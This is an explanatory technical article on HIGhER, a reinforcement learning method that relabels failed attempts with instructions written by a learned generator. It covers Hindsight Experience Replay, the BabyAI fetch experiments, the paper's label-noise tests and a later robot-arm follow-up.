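# HIGhER: hindsight language relabeling for instruction-following agents, by Cideron, Seurin, Strub and Pietquin

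## The problem: learning to follow instructions when almost every attempt fails

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. HIGhER (Hindsight Generation for Experience Replay) is a reinforcement learning method for agents that receive an instruction in words and earn a reward only if they carry it out. When such an agent fails, a second neural network writes an instruction that fits what the agent did, and the failed attempt goes back into the training data as a success at that instruction. Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2020) presented the method as an extension of Hindsight Experience Replay (HER), a 2017 technique that relabels failures in the same way for goals such as positions in space.

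### The task and the learner

The agent is in a square room laid out as a grid, with ten objects placed at random. It receives an instruction such as "fetch a tiny light blue ball". At each step it can go forward, turn left, turn right or pick something up, and it sees only a patch of cells in front of it. The attempt ends when the agent picks up any object or runs out of steps, and it earns a reward only if it picked up an object that matches the description. The Farama Foundation's *Fetch*, a simpler task of the same kind whose instructions name only a colour and a type of object, also ends the attempt without a reward when the agent picks up the wrong object.

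The agent must learn to find objects it cannot always see and to ground the language, which means working out that "ball" refers to a shape and "blue" to a colour. It learns both from a single reward signal, which doesn't show which of the two it got wrong. If the instruction is to find a blue ball, an agent that walks competently to a large red key gets the same zero reward as one that spins on the spot until time runs out.

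A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action, which here is a neural network. A *trajectory* is the record of the states the agent saw, the actions it took and the rewards it received during one attempt, from start to end. A *goal-conditioned* agent has a policy that takes both a goal and the state as input, so one network can pursue many goals. Here, the goal is the instruction. A reward is *sparse* when the agent receives it only for completing the whole task.

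To choose well, the agent needs an estimate of what each action will eventually be worth. The Q-function expresses this:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a,g)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ g\right]$$

This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* under goal *g* and then follows policy π. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

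DQN, the deep Q-network, trains a neural network to approximate this function for the best possible policy. After each step, it moves the network's estimate slightly towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to explore. DQN stores the agent's past steps in a *replay buffer* and repeatedly draws random batches from it for training. Much of this data comes from older versions of the policy. DQN can still use it because the algorithm is *off-policy*, meaning that it learns about one way of behaving from data collected while behaving in another.

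If every reward in the buffer is zero, every target is just a discounted estimate that is itself drifting towards zero, so the network learns that all actions are worth the same. A few lucky successes help less than one might hope. Seurin (2021) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Learning to Interact, Interacting to Learn*, that plain DQN ended up picking an object at random on this task, which succeeds about one time in ten with ten objects in the room. The training instructions covered 240 different objects. At that rate, the agent would succeed with a given object's description roughly once in 2,400 attempts across all instructions, and it could not tell from that one success which words in the description had mattered.

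### Hindsight Experience Replay

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (HER), observed that a failed attempt at one goal is often a good attempt at another. In their example, a hockey player's shot passes to the right of the net but would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Most of their experiments used a simulated robot arm. Suppose the arm has to push a box to a target point on a table, and the box stops well short of it. HER then proceeds as follows.

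1. The arm acts with the target point *g* as its goal, and the algorithm records every transition: the state, the action and the state that followed.
2. These transitions go into the replay buffer with *g* attached. The box never reached *g*, so each of them carries a reward of −1, the penalty for any step that leaves the goal unmet.
3. The algorithm looks up where the box came to rest and calls that point *g′*.
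4. It stores the same transitions a second time with *g′* in place of *g*, and works out the rewards afresh. At the end of the trajectory the box is now exactly where it should be, and the penalty disappears.
5. Training continues on random batches that mix both copies.

Replacing the goal like this is called *relabeling*. The data stays valid because the goal affects what the arm does but not how a box slides across a table. Relabeling requires an off-policy algorithm, because the arm was acting under goal *g* while the network is now learning about *g′*.

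The gain from HER can be very large. Andrychowicz and colleagues built a toy problem in which the state is a string of *n* bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent must reach a target string. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so an agent that explores blindly will practically never see a success. DQN alone solved the problem only up to 13 bits, while DQN with HER solved it up to 50. They also tested three robot tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck to a point beyond the arm's reach, and picking a box up and placing it) using DDPG, an algorithm related to DQN that handles continuous movements. DDPG solved all three almost perfectly with HER and none without it. To help the pick-and-place agent, they started half of its training attempts with the box already in the gripper, although they later found a way to do without this.

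The choice of substitute goal also matters. The simplest version, which HIGhER builds on, uses the final state of the trajectory. Andrychowicz and colleagues got better results by relabeling each transition with four or eight states drawn at random from later in the same trajectory. Only this variant came close to a perfect score on the sliding task.

### What changes when the goal is a sentence

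HER requires someone to supply two functions. The *predicate* $f_g(s)$ returns 1 if state $s$ satisfies goal $g$ and 0 otherwise. The *mapping* $m(s)$ returns a goal that state $s$ satisfies, so $f_{m(s)}(s)=1$ for every $s$. The algorithm needs the mapping in step 3 above and the predicate in steps 2 and 4.

When goals are positions, both the mapping and the predicate are easy to define. The simulation state already contains the box's coordinates, so the mapping copies them, $m(s)=s_{\text{object}}$. The predicate checks whether the box lies within a small distance ε of the target, $|g-s_{\text{object}}|\le\varepsilon$. Andrychowicz and colleagues called the assumption "not very restrictive", which is true for goals of this kind.

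The agent's view is an array of numbers and the instruction is a string of words, so an instruction like "fetch a tiny light blue ball" can't be copied directly from a state. Something has to translate from one to the other. Using whole states as goals would avoid this translation, but Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019) explain in *ACTRCE* why states are a poor way to represent some goals. An agent that has to walk up to an object in a three-dimensional room can arrive from many directions, and each gives a different image. All of these images satisfy the goal, but no subset of their pixels expresses it. Language can also express goals that no single position can encode, such as Seurin's example, "fetch a ball that is not blue".

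Outside a simulator, the predicate is missing too. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018), the platform on which HIGhER was later tested, includes a verifier that checks whether the agent's actions fulfil a given instruction. This verifier is an *oracle*, a perfect source of judgements, which exists because the programmers know where every object is and what every word means. In a real kitchen, a person would have to check whether the agent had followed the instruction.

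In principle, an oracle of this kind could also supply the mapping, by trying every possible instruction on the final state and keeping one that the verifier accepts. This is quick for a few hundred instructions, but BabyAI's full instruction language contains 2.48 × 10¹⁹, so for anything beyond a small task the mapping has to produce an instruction directly.

### The alternatives in 2019

Demonstrations were the most common way around the problem. If a person or a program shows the agent successful trajectories, the agent can imitate them instead of having to find its first reward by chance. This works, but Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that deep-learning methods need hundreds of thousands of demonstrations, or else millions of queries to the reward function. *BabyAI 1.1* (2020) reports that for going to a named object in a single room with distractors, 5,000 demonstrations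 gave success rates of 72 to 84 per cent, depending on the network, and 50,000 gave 95 per cent or more. For putting one object next to another, 5,000 demonstrations gave at best 22 per cent, and 50,000 gave between 81 and 91 per cent. On BabyAI, a hand-programmed bot can produce these demonstrations without taking up human time. In *Self-Educated Language Agent with Hindsight Experience Replay for Instruction Following*, Cideron, Seurin and colleagues objected to the number of human demonstrations the approach needs in other environments, and set out to learn both movement and language from scratch.

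Another option was to make the reward less sparse by hand, which is known as reward shaping. In the fetch task, one can give the agent a quarter of a point for each of the four attributes (size, shade, colour and type) that the object it holds shares with the instruction. This helped, but someone has to know the attributes in advance and write code to compare them. Shaping can also fail badly. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several rewards based on the distance between the box and its target, and their agents, with or without HER, solved none of the three robot tasks. They suggest this was because the distance reward differs from the condition for success, and because penalizing moves in the wrong direction can teach the agent not to touch the box at all, which they observed in some runs.

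ACTRCE (Augmenting Experience via Teacher's Advice) came closest to HIGhER. Chan and colleagues kept HER and supplied the missing mapping with a teacher who describes in words what the agent has achieved. If the instruction was "Go to the armor" and the agent ended up at a blue torch, the teacher says "Go to blue torch", and the trajectory enters the replay buffer under that instruction with a reward of 1. The method also adds descriptions of goals the agent did not achieve, without that reward, because the team found that training needed negative examples. Because several sentences can describe the same state (a blue torch may also be the largest blue object in the room), the method can use several teachers, each giving a different description.

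The results were good evidence for relabeling with language. In rooms with seven objects, built on the video game Doom, DQN alone succeeded in 8 per cent of attempts and ACTRCE in 80 per cent. On instructions that joined two tasks with "and", DQN succeeded in about 12 per cent and ACTRCE in about 97 per cent. When Chan and colleagues replaced the sentences with arbitrary codes, one per instruction, ACTRCE's success rate on the joined instructions fell to 24 per cent, so part of its success came from the structure of language. Each average comes from only two training runs, but gaps this large are unlikely to be luck.

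The weak point is the teacher. Chan and colleagues mention that a human could do the job, but in their experiments a program wrote the descriptions from the game's internal state, so it was another oracle. They found that the agent learned comparably well with advice during only the first 1 per cent of training frames. That makes a human teacher more plausible, though perhaps not by much, because some of their Doom runs lasted 16 million frames and somebody would still have to watch and describe 160,000 frames of play. They also noted that replacing the teacher with a learned model would require a generator that produces an instruction from a state. HIGhER trains such a generator on the agent's own successes.

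### Authors and versions

Geoffrey Cideron, Mathieu Seurin, Florian Strub and Olivier Pietquin first called the method Textual Hindsight Experience Replay (THER). They used that name in *Self-Educated Language Agent With Hindsight Experience Replay For Instruction Following*, which they posted online on 21 October 2019 and presented later that year at ViGIL, a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. At the time, Cideron and Seurin were at the University of Lille, Strub was at DeepMind and Pietquin was at Google Brain. The peer-reviewed version, which renamed the method HIGhER, appeared in December 2020 at the IEEE Symposium Series on Computational Intelligence. It kept the core idea but included longer experiments and a more detailed analysis of the generator.

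Pietquin, by then at Google Research in Paris, is the last and senior author. He directed Seurin's thesis, with Philippe Preux as co-director. Seurin defended it in September 2021, and its fourth chapter gives a fuller account of HIGhER. The thesis's list of publications marks Cideron and Seurin with asterisks, which usually indicates equal contribution. All four authors share the claims in both papers, and neither paper attributes any claim to Pietquin alone.

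## How to run HIGhER, step by step

HIGhER trains two neural networks side by side, the agent's policy and a generator that writes an instruction from the final state of an attempt. It also keeps a replay buffer and a dataset that pairs each final state with an instruction it satisfied, both of which start empty.

### Acting and storing

Each attempt begins when the environment picks the attributes of one object and turns them into a sentence. According to the appendix of *Self-Educated Language Agent With Hindsight Experience Replay For Instruction Following*, the sentence opens with one of five phrases, such as "go fetch a" or "you must fetch a". The size, shade and colour follow in random order, and the type of object comes last. A sentence that names all four attributes can be worded in 30 ways.

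The agent then acts until the attempt ends. After each step, the algorithm stores the transition $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1}, g)$, which is the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the instruction. It then updates the Q-network on a random batch from the replay buffer. (The running text of both the workshop paper and Seurin's thesis has these batches coming from the dataset of pairs. This must be a slip, because the pairs contain no actions or rewards, and the pseudocode in both names the replay buffer.)

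HIGhER needs an off-policy learner for the same reason as HER, and DQN's training target shows why swapping the instruction later is legitimate:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a', g)$$

The agent's action affects this target only through the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The target doesn't depend on why the agent chose the action, so it remains valid under a new instruction as long as the reward is right for that instruction. This lets DQN learn from relabeled attempts. On-policy algorithms usually can't, because they need actions that the current policy chose for the current goal. However, Seurin mentions that Rauber and colleagues adapted relabeling to policy-gradient methods, which are usually on-policy.

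### When the attempt succeeds

If the agent picks up a matching object, the algorithm saves the final state and the instruction as a training pair for the generator. Nobody has to describe the scene, because the instruction was already given and the reward confirms that the final state satisfies it.

A failure is much less informative. Suppose the agent was told to fetch a tiny light blue ball and ended up with a large dark red key. The zero reward rules out one description of the key and leaves 299 others. Failures are described in the workshop paper as possible negative examples, but its method trains the generator only on successes. This makes the training ordinary supervised learning, with a correct answer for every input. But the generator can't learn anything until the agent has succeeded a number of times by luck.

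The final state is enough for this task. Picking up any object ends the attempt, so no earlier state could satisfy an instruction to fetch something, and the HER variant that draws substitute goals from several later states would add no useful ones. The final state would not be enough for an instruction such as "open the door, then fetch the key", because the order of events matters. Seurin suggests judging success on the whole trajectory in such cases. The generator would presumably have to take the whole trajectory as input too.

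The sources differ on how often to train the generator. The pseudocode updates it after every success, while the main text describes updates "at regular intervals". Elsewhere in the thesis, Seurin describes training it until convergence as new pairs come in. Any of these schedules is compatible with the rest of the method, because the generator learns from stored pairs and never acts in the environment.

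### When the attempt fails

After a failure, the generator can write a new instruction $\hat g$ for the final state. The algorithm then stores the transitions a second time with $\hat g$ in place of $g$. Both copies go into the replay buffer, according to the caption to Seurin's diagram of the method, although the pseudocode, read literally, overwrites the old instruction. The original copy is worth keeping because it correctly records that picking up that key earned nothing under the instruction to fetch a blue ball.

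Relabeling has to wait until the generator has had some training, because an untrained one produces more or less random instructions, which would fill the buffer with mismatched examples. The 2019 pseudocode checks that the generator's accuracy is "high enough" but doesn't give a threshold. The version in Seurin's thesis splits the successful pairs into a training set and a validation set, and relabels only once the validation set is big enough and the generator scores well on it. This guards against a generator that has merely memorized its first few hundred pairs.

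The score can be any measure of language quality. Seurin's examples are parser accuracy, which checks whether the attributes are correct, and BLEU, a machine translation measure that counts the word sequences two sentences share. The parser suits this task better. "Get a large dark red key" and "you must fetch a red dark large key" mean the same thing but share few word sequences, so BLEU would penalize a good label. But someone has to write the parser and know the attributes in advance.

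The reported experiments used an even simpler trigger, turning on the generator after 1,000 successful attempts. An agent that picks objects at random succeeds one time in ten, so it would need about 10,000 attempts to get there.

From then on, each network produces training data for the other. Relabeled attempts give the agent more rewarded examples, so it improves and succeeds more often, and each new success gives the generator another correct pair. The method relies on the generator learning faster than the agent. This is plausible because the generator only has to name the object in front of the agent, while the agent has to understand the instruction and find its way to the object.

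### The two networks

The generator's encoder compresses the final view, and its decoder turns the result into words. The view is a grid of seven by seven cells, with three numbers per cell that encode properties such as the type and colour of its contents. In the 2019 version, three convolutional layers scan the grid for local patterns. Their output becomes the initial hidden state of a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory forward. The GRU starts from a start-of-sentence marker. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in a 27-word vocabulary. The most likely word becomes the next input, and generation stops when that word is the end marker.

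Training minimizes the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the words of the true instruction $w_1, \dots, w_L$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}, s_T)$$

The loss is low when the network assigns each correct word a high probability, given the final state $s_T$ and the correct words before it. Training with the correct earlier words instead of the network's own guesses is called *teacher forcing*. It speeds up and stabilizes learning because one early mistake doesn't spoil the rest of the sentence. The loss can't reach zero here because the opening phrase and the order of the attributes are random, so the network can't predict them from the picture.

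The agent's network combines visual input with the instruction. The agent sees only part of the room, so in 2019 the visual input was its last four views. A convolutional network encodes each view, and an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, merges them into 64 numbers. A separate recurrent network, a GRU, turns the instruction into 128 numbers. Further layers take both and output a Q-value for each of the four actions through a *dueling* head, which estimates the value of the state separately from the advantage of each action. The agent also uses double Q-learning, a correction for DQN's tendency to overestimate values.

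The later version kept this overall design but changed many of the settings. The table compares the workshop appendix with Seurin's thesis.

| Setting | Generator, 2019 | Generator, thesis | Agent, 2019 | Agent, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional filters per layer | 16, 32, 256 | 32, 64, 128 | 16, 32, 64 | 32, 64, 128 |
| Word embedding size | 128 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| GRU size | 256 | 256 | 128 | 128 |
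| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | not given | 0.00001 |
| Batch size | not given | 128 | not given | 128 |
| Dropout | none listed | 0.5 | none listed | none |
| Replay | does not apply | does not apply | uniform | prioritized |

The change in the last row is the most likely to affect learning. In 2019, the agent drew past transitions from the buffer with equal probability. The 2020 version, as Seurin describes it, uses prioritized replay, which draws more often on transitions that the network predicts badly. When most rewards are zero, the few transitions with a reward tend to be among these, so the agent revisits them more often. This would help plain DQN as well as HIGhER, but it makes the 2019 and 2020 success rates hard to compare directly.

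Seurin also lists a discount factor of 0.99 and a buffer size of 20,000, without specifying whether that means transitions or whole trajectories. If it means transitions, the buffer holds only 500 attempts of the full 40 steps, and relabeled copies take up part of that space. The caption to Seurin's architecture diagram puts a softmax (a layer that outputs probabilities) at the end of the policy network. Anyone rebuilding the agent should ignore it, because in the text the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, as DQN requires.

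### One attempt, relabeled

Suppose the instruction is "fetch a tiny light blue ball". The agent wanders the room and at step 23 picks up a large dark red key. The attempt ends, and the buffer holds 23 transitions, all with a reward of zero. The generator has passed its test, so the algorithm runs it on the final state, and it outputs "get a large dark red key". The algorithm stores the 23 transitions again under this instruction, with a reward of 1 on the last. The table shows four of them, with made-up movements and a discount factor of 0.99.

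| Step | Action | Reward for "fetch a tiny light blue ball" | Reward for "get a large dark red key" | Value of the state before this step, under the new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forward | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 13 | turn left | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 22 | forward | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 23 | pick up | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

Both copies have the same states and actions. The final column shows the values after training has spread the single reward back along the path. At first the network learns only that picking up the key at step 23 is worth 1. When a later batch includes step 22, that step's target is 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. Step 21 then gets 0.99 × 0.99, and so on back to the first state, which is worth 0.99²² ≈ 0.80.

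These values assume that the agent follows the same path again. If it could have reached the key in 12 steps, the first state's true value would be 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.90, and DQN can learn this by combining information from different attempts. The relabeled copy gives the agent a worked example of finding and picking up a large dark red key, which the original copy did not provide.

### What reward does a relabeled attempt get?

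Suppose the generator gets one word wrong and writes "get a large dark green key". The result depends on where the reward of 1 comes from, and the descriptions of the method differ on this.

In the abstract of the 2020 paper, Cideron and colleagues write that HIGhER "relabels the episode with a positive reward". Seurin's diagram likewise gives the relabeled attempt a final reward of 1. On this account the reward is fixed: whatever the generator writes counts as achieved. The pseudocode, in both the workshop paper and the thesis, instead recomputes the reward as $\hat r = r(s_t, a_t, \hat g)$, using the same reward function that scored the original attempt. (The running text offers yet another formula, which keeps the old rewards. Taken literally, it would leave every reward at zero and make relabeling pointless, so it is probably a misprint.)

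With a fixed reward, a wrong label puts a false success in the buffer, such as an example in which picking up a red key fulfils a request for a green one. The example still teaches the agent something about "large", "dark" and "key", because those three attributes are right. Real attempts can also counteract the error. If the environment later asks for a large dark green key and the agent brings the red one, that attempt goes into the buffer with a reward of zero. The network's estimate then settles between the two rewards, near 0.5 if half of the relevant examples carry a 1 and half a 0.

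Recomputing the reward turns the same mistake into an ordinary failure. The key is red, so the reward function returns zero for "green", and the agent gets another true example of what doesn't count as a green key. A bad label wastes space in the buffer, but the agent learns nothing false from it. Recomputing the reward requires a predicate that can judge any instruction after the attempt. BabyAI has one, but an environment that only computes rewards for the original instruction does not.

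*ETHER* (Denamganaï, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023), a later method that tries to learn the predicate as well, calls the environment's own reward the *behavioural* reward and the one used for relabeled attempts the *learning* reward. It also states that HIGhER guarantees that the two agree. They do agree on the pairs the generator trains on, and they agree by definition if the reward is recomputed. With a fixed reward, they disagree whenever the generator makes a mistake. For the "green" label, the learning reward is 1, while the behavioural reward would be 0.

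The fixed reward fits the stated purpose of HIGhER better. Seurin stresses that the method beats DQN with "the exact same amount of information", which would not be true if it also queried the reward function about each new instruction. He also worries that a poorly trained generator might harm the agent in some environments, which is a much bigger danger if wrong labels earn rewards. Still, the pseudocode is the most precise description of the method, and it appeared in the same form twice. Anyone implementing HIGhER has to choose a version and should report which one they used, because only the version with a fixed reward can run where no predicate exists.

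### Attempts that end with nothing picked up

Some attempts run out of time before the agent picks anything up, and these made up 54 per cent of the stored transitions on average. Neither the workshop paper nor the thesis specifies whether HIGhER relabels them. In the pseudocode, every unsuccessful attempt goes to the generator once the gate is open. But Seurin counts timed-out attempts separately from relabeled ones when he describes the contents of the replay buffer, which suggests that they may not have been relabeled in the experiments.

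The generator can't correctly label an attempt that runs out of time before the agent picks anything up. All its training examples end with the agent holding an object, and its vocabulary has no way to express "nothing", so it will describe some object anyway. If every relabeled attempt gets a fixed success reward, the agent learns that running out of time fulfils an instruction to fetch something. If the reward is recomputed instead, it will be zero, and the only harm is that the attempt takes up space in the replay buffer.

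Denamganaï and colleagues compared a perfect labeler that gives an empty instruction to any state in which the agent holds nothing with one that instead describes the surroundings, for example "wall in front, blue box on the right". After a million observations, the agent with empty instructions succeeded in 74 per cent of attempts and the agent with descriptions in 62 per cent, with standard errors of about 7 and 4 points. The gap could be partly chance, but it suggests that it is better not to invent goals for an agent that picked nothing up. In the fetch task, the simplest safeguard is to skip relabeling whenever the agent ends empty-handed. This loses nothing, because such an attempt satisfies none of the instructions that the environment can give.

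## What the experiments show, and how accurate the labels must be

A generator trained on a few hundred lucky successes will make mistakes, so before testing the whole method, Cideron and colleagues measured how many wrong labels an agent can tolerate and how quickly a generator improves.

Cideron et al. ran every experiment on the BabyAI fetch task, in a room of 10 by 10 cells with ten objects and a limit of 40 steps. Every object is a key or a ball, in one of six colours, five shades and five sizes, which makes 300 kinds of object. They trained on 240 of these and held out the other 60. Every word in a held-out description also occurs in training, but the full combination, such as "large dark blue key", does not. Each result averages five runs with different random seeds. Seurin notes that comparable work at the time used fewer goals, for example 55 training and 15 test instructions.

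### Training on wrong labels

For the first test, Cideron and colleagues replaced the generator with a program that produced the correct label, then swapped each of its four attributes for a wrong value with probability *p*. A label was therefore fully correct with probability $(1-p)^4$, which is 41 per cent at *p* = 0.2 and 6 per cent at *p* = 0.5. Even at *p* = 0.5, the agent performed about 80 per cent as well as one with perfect labels. At *p* = 0.8, when about one label in 600 was fully correct, it did better than plain DQN.

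The agent can learn from labels that are often wrong because DQN takes the action with the highest estimate, so the right object only needs a higher estimate than the wrong ones. If the agent keeps picking up blue objects and *p* is 0.5, half of the labels contain "blue" and each of the other five colours appears in a tenth of them. Over many attempts, blue objects are paired with the word "blue" five times as often as with any other colour.

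The noise affects some attributes more than others. There are only two types of object, so at *p* = 0.5 the labels carry no information about whether the object was a key or a ball. At *p* = 0.8 they carry no information about size or shade, and the type is wrong four times out of five. At that level, the agent probably benefits mainly from practice in walking up to objects and picking them up.

Cideron and colleagues also asked whether the room made label errors matter less. On average, 1.7 attributes are enough to distinguish an object from the other nine. But two objects share at least one attribute about 70 per cent of the time, and the agent doesn't know which words in a label are wrong. The researchers took this as evidence that the robustness comes from HER and not just from the room.

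The redundancy probably matters more than they allow. Suppose an agent finds its way perfectly but understands only some of the words, and picks at random among the objects that fit those words. If each of the other nine objects fits with probability *q*, the agent succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1-(1-q)^{10}}{10\,q}$$

The agent succeeds half the time with colour alone, where *q* is 1/6, and 86 per cent of the time with colour and size, where *q* is 1/30. An agent can therefore do well here without learning every attribute.

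There are two other reasons to be cautious about the 80 per cent. First, the program's errors were random and tended to cancel out, whereas a trained generator may make consistent errors that averaging won't correct, such as calling every purple object blue. Second, the result depends on how relabeled attempts are rewarded. If the environment recomputes the reward, nearly all the wrong labels earn zero, and the test shows only that an agent needs few extra successes. The test shows tolerance of false successes only if every relabeled attempt earns a fixed reward. Cideron and colleagues conclude that HER works with "partially correct goals", which fits the fixed reward better.

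### How quickly the generator learns

For the second test, they trained the generator on its own, on artificial pairs of final states and matching instructions. A label counted as correct only if all four attributes were right, and a random guess would succeed once in 300 tries. The generator reached about 20 per cent accuracy with 1,000 pairs and 70 per cent with 5,000. It labeled some held-out combinations of attributes correctly with fewer than 1,000 pairs, and the accuracy gap between familiar and held-out combinations slowly narrowed with training. This suggests it was learning what the separate words mean and not just memorizing whole descriptions.

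Even when a generator's accuracy is only 20 per cent, most of its wrong labels are partly right. In the workshop version, Cideron and colleagues calculated that if errors are spread evenly over the four attributes, each attribute is correct $0.2^{1/4}$ = 67 per cent of the time. This corresponds to *p* = 0.33 in the noise test, which is less noise than the level at which the agent kept 80 per cent of its performance. By the same calculation, a generator with 78 per cent accuracy gets each attribute right 94 per cent of the time.

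The kinds of errors also change during training, as two examples from Seurin show. For a small, very light green key, the generator wrote "get a neutral very light tiny ball" after training on 200 pairs, with only the shade right. After 1,000 pairs, the only mistake was calling the key a ball, and after 10,000 the whole description was correct. For a giant dark grey ball, the sentence after 200 pairs included the colour, the size and "neutral" twice each, but didn't name the object. After 1,000 pairs, the sentence had all four attributes.

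Seurin tracked three quantities on final states with held-out objects: how many of the four correct attributes appear in the sentence, how many words are irrelevant to the object, and how many attributes are repeated. The first is not enough alone, because a sentence that listed every attribute in the vocabulary would get a perfect score. Over training, the sentences included more correct attributes and fewer irrelevant words, and repetition stayed low.

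Another experiment trained the generator on 10,000 pairs, then counted how many sequences of *n* words from the true instruction also appeared in the generated one. Even a perfect generator can't score 100 per cent, because the wording is partly random, so Seurin used two references for comparison. The upper reference was the true instruction with its attributes shuffled and a new opening phrase drawn at random. For the lower one, he also drew the attributes at random. The generator came close to the upper reference. All scores fell quickly as *n* grew, because longer sequences are less likely to stay intact after shuffling.

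### The full method

The main experiment trained the agent and the instruction generator together. After 5 million steps, plain DQN's success rate was still at the chance level of about 10 per cent. DQN with HER and an oracle that provided perfect labels quickly reached 40 per cent, as did DQN with the hand-shaped reward. HIGhER's generator was only about 18 per cent accurate when relabeling began, but the agent's success rate started to rise at once and soon came close to the rate achieved with oracle labels. The generator's accuracy reached 78 per cent by the end.

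The workshop version had reported the same pattern with lower numbers. The oracle agent succeeded 35 per cent of the time, and the generator was 65 per cent accurate after 3 million steps. The cause of the improvement is unclear. Seurin's thesis describes prioritized replay, but the extended version of *Self-Educated Language Agent With Hindsight Experience Replay For Instruction Following* gives the same figures as the thesis and describes a uniform buffer of 50,000. Its appendix shows that the share of random actions fell from 100 to 5 per cent over 100,000 steps for the oracle agent, and over 500,000 steps for DQN and HIGhER. This difference may explain part of the oracle's early lead.

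Cideron and colleagues write that HIGhER matches the oracle. Seurin repeats this in his thesis but adds that a gap remains, because the generator sometimes labels attempts incorrectly. They also all write that HIGhER, unlike reward shaping, can't change which policy is optimal. That is true when the labels are correct or the environment recomputes the reward, but not when attempts with wrong labels receive a fixed reward.

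Another experiment varied when the generator was switched on. Starting it after 0, 1,000 or 2,000 successes, when its accuracy was roughly 0, 20 or 50 per cent, made no difference to the final success rate. The inaccurate early labels may have done little harm because the buffer was small. It held 50,000 transitions, so 5 million steps would refill it a hundred times, and the worst labels would soon be replaced. A much larger buffer would keep them for longer.

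Cideron and colleagues infer from these results that the two networks do keep improving each other, in what they call a "virtuous circle". They point to the changing contents of the replay buffer, leaving out attempts that ran out of time:

| Stage of training | Real successes | Relabeled attempts | Failures under the original instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the generator starts | about 10% | none | about 90% |
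| Just after it starts | 10% | 40% | about 50% |
| After 5 million steps | 60% | 15% | about 25% |

The buffer clearly shows half of the circle, in which the agent succeeds more often and each success adds a training pair. The evidence that better labels keep improving the agent is weaker. The noise test suggests that an agent loses little with labels at the 20 per cent level, and starting the generator at 50 per cent accuracy was no better than starting it at 20. Most of the benefit may come from having roughly correct labels. One could test this by freezing the generator after its first 1,000 pairs and checking whether the agent does any worse.

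The comparison with the oracle shows that label quality did not limit the agent's performance. It doesn't show that the agent became good at the task, because its 40 per cent success rate is below the 50 per cent that an agent with perfect navigation would achieve by understanding only the colour words. The buffer gives some evidence that the agent understood more than colour. At the end, its ratio of successes to failures was 60 to 25, so roughly 70 per cent of the objects the agent picked up were the right ones. If the overall success rate was still near 40 per cent, many of the remaining failures were attempts that ran out of time. With better navigation, the agent could reach a higher success rate, and the generator's mistakes might then limit it more.

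These results all come from one kind of room and an artificial language in which every instruction has the same form. People describe objects in many more ways and leave details out.

### From a grid to a robot arm

*Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Röder, Eppe and Wermter, 2022) applies the idea to a simulated robot arm with seven joints. The arm has to touch one of two objects without moving either much. The instructions use the verbs "reach", "touch" or "contact". The base learner is soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm for continuous movements.

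They tested two ways of relabeling. HEIR (Hindsight Expert Instruction Replay) takes its labels from an oracle in the simulator. HIPSS (Hindsight Instruction Prediction from State Sequences) trains a generator on the agent's own successes, as HIGhER does, but this generator reads the whole sequence of states up to contact. Röder's later work on the same arm, *Language Grounding in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Goal-Oriented Robotics* (2026), explains that a single state can't distinguish pushing an object from sliding it, or show that the robot has grasped something. Both methods relabel an attempt only if the arm touched the wrong object, which avoids inventing a label for an attempt in which nothing happened.

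Röder and colleagues did not run HIGhER itself. They noted that its code was not public and its architecture was limited to the grid world. They released their own code.

Röder and colleagues also used HEIR to compare three ways of choosing which transitions to relabel. The *episode* strategy draws them from the steps up to the wrong touch, *final* takes the touch and the steps just before it, and *future* draws from the touch and everything after it. (In the original HER, "future" refers to where the substitute goal comes from.) The touch earns the full reward, and the other chosen steps get a penalty of −0.9 instead of the usual −1. The *future* strategy did at least twice as well as *final*, and *episode* did worst, although each result comes from only three runs. Röder and colleagues suggest that the states after a touch are useful because they resemble the goal.

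The main comparison used four versions of the task. The last two columns show mean success with learned word representations, which worked better than fixed codes for each word.

| Version | Colours | Shapes | Instructions | HEIR | HIPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 3 | 1 | 9 | 82% | 84% |
| Color | 9 | 1 | 27 | 41% | 37% |
| Shape | 3 | 3 | 27 | 60% | 66% |
| ColorShape | 9 | 3 | 81 | 22% | 40% |

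Röder and colleagues put the improvement from self-generated labels at one third, but it varied a great deal between versions. In Default, relabeling mainly made later training more stable. In Color, HEIR learned faster than plain SAC for the first 500,000 steps and then more slowly. In Shape, both methods beat plain SAC. The largest gain was in ColorShape, where HIPSS levelled off at about 65 per cent success, against 40 per cent for plain SAC and 30 for HEIR. Only HIPSS clearly beat the roughly 50 per cent that an arm would achieve by always reaching one of the two objects on the table and ignoring the instruction.

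It is odd that learned labels should beat perfect ones. The HIPSS generator got only 70 to 85 per cent of words right, and Röder and colleagues suggested that this noise made the agent more robust. They also suspected *hindsight bias*, the mistaken assumption that the agent would have behaved in the same way under the new instruction. For a trajectory τ, an original instruction *g* and a substitute *g′*, the bias is

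$$B(\tau)=\log p(\tau\mid g')-\log p(\tau\mid g)$$

Early in training, the arm touches objects mostly by chance. HEIR has a perfect label for each of these contacts from the start, so it can fill the training batches with them.

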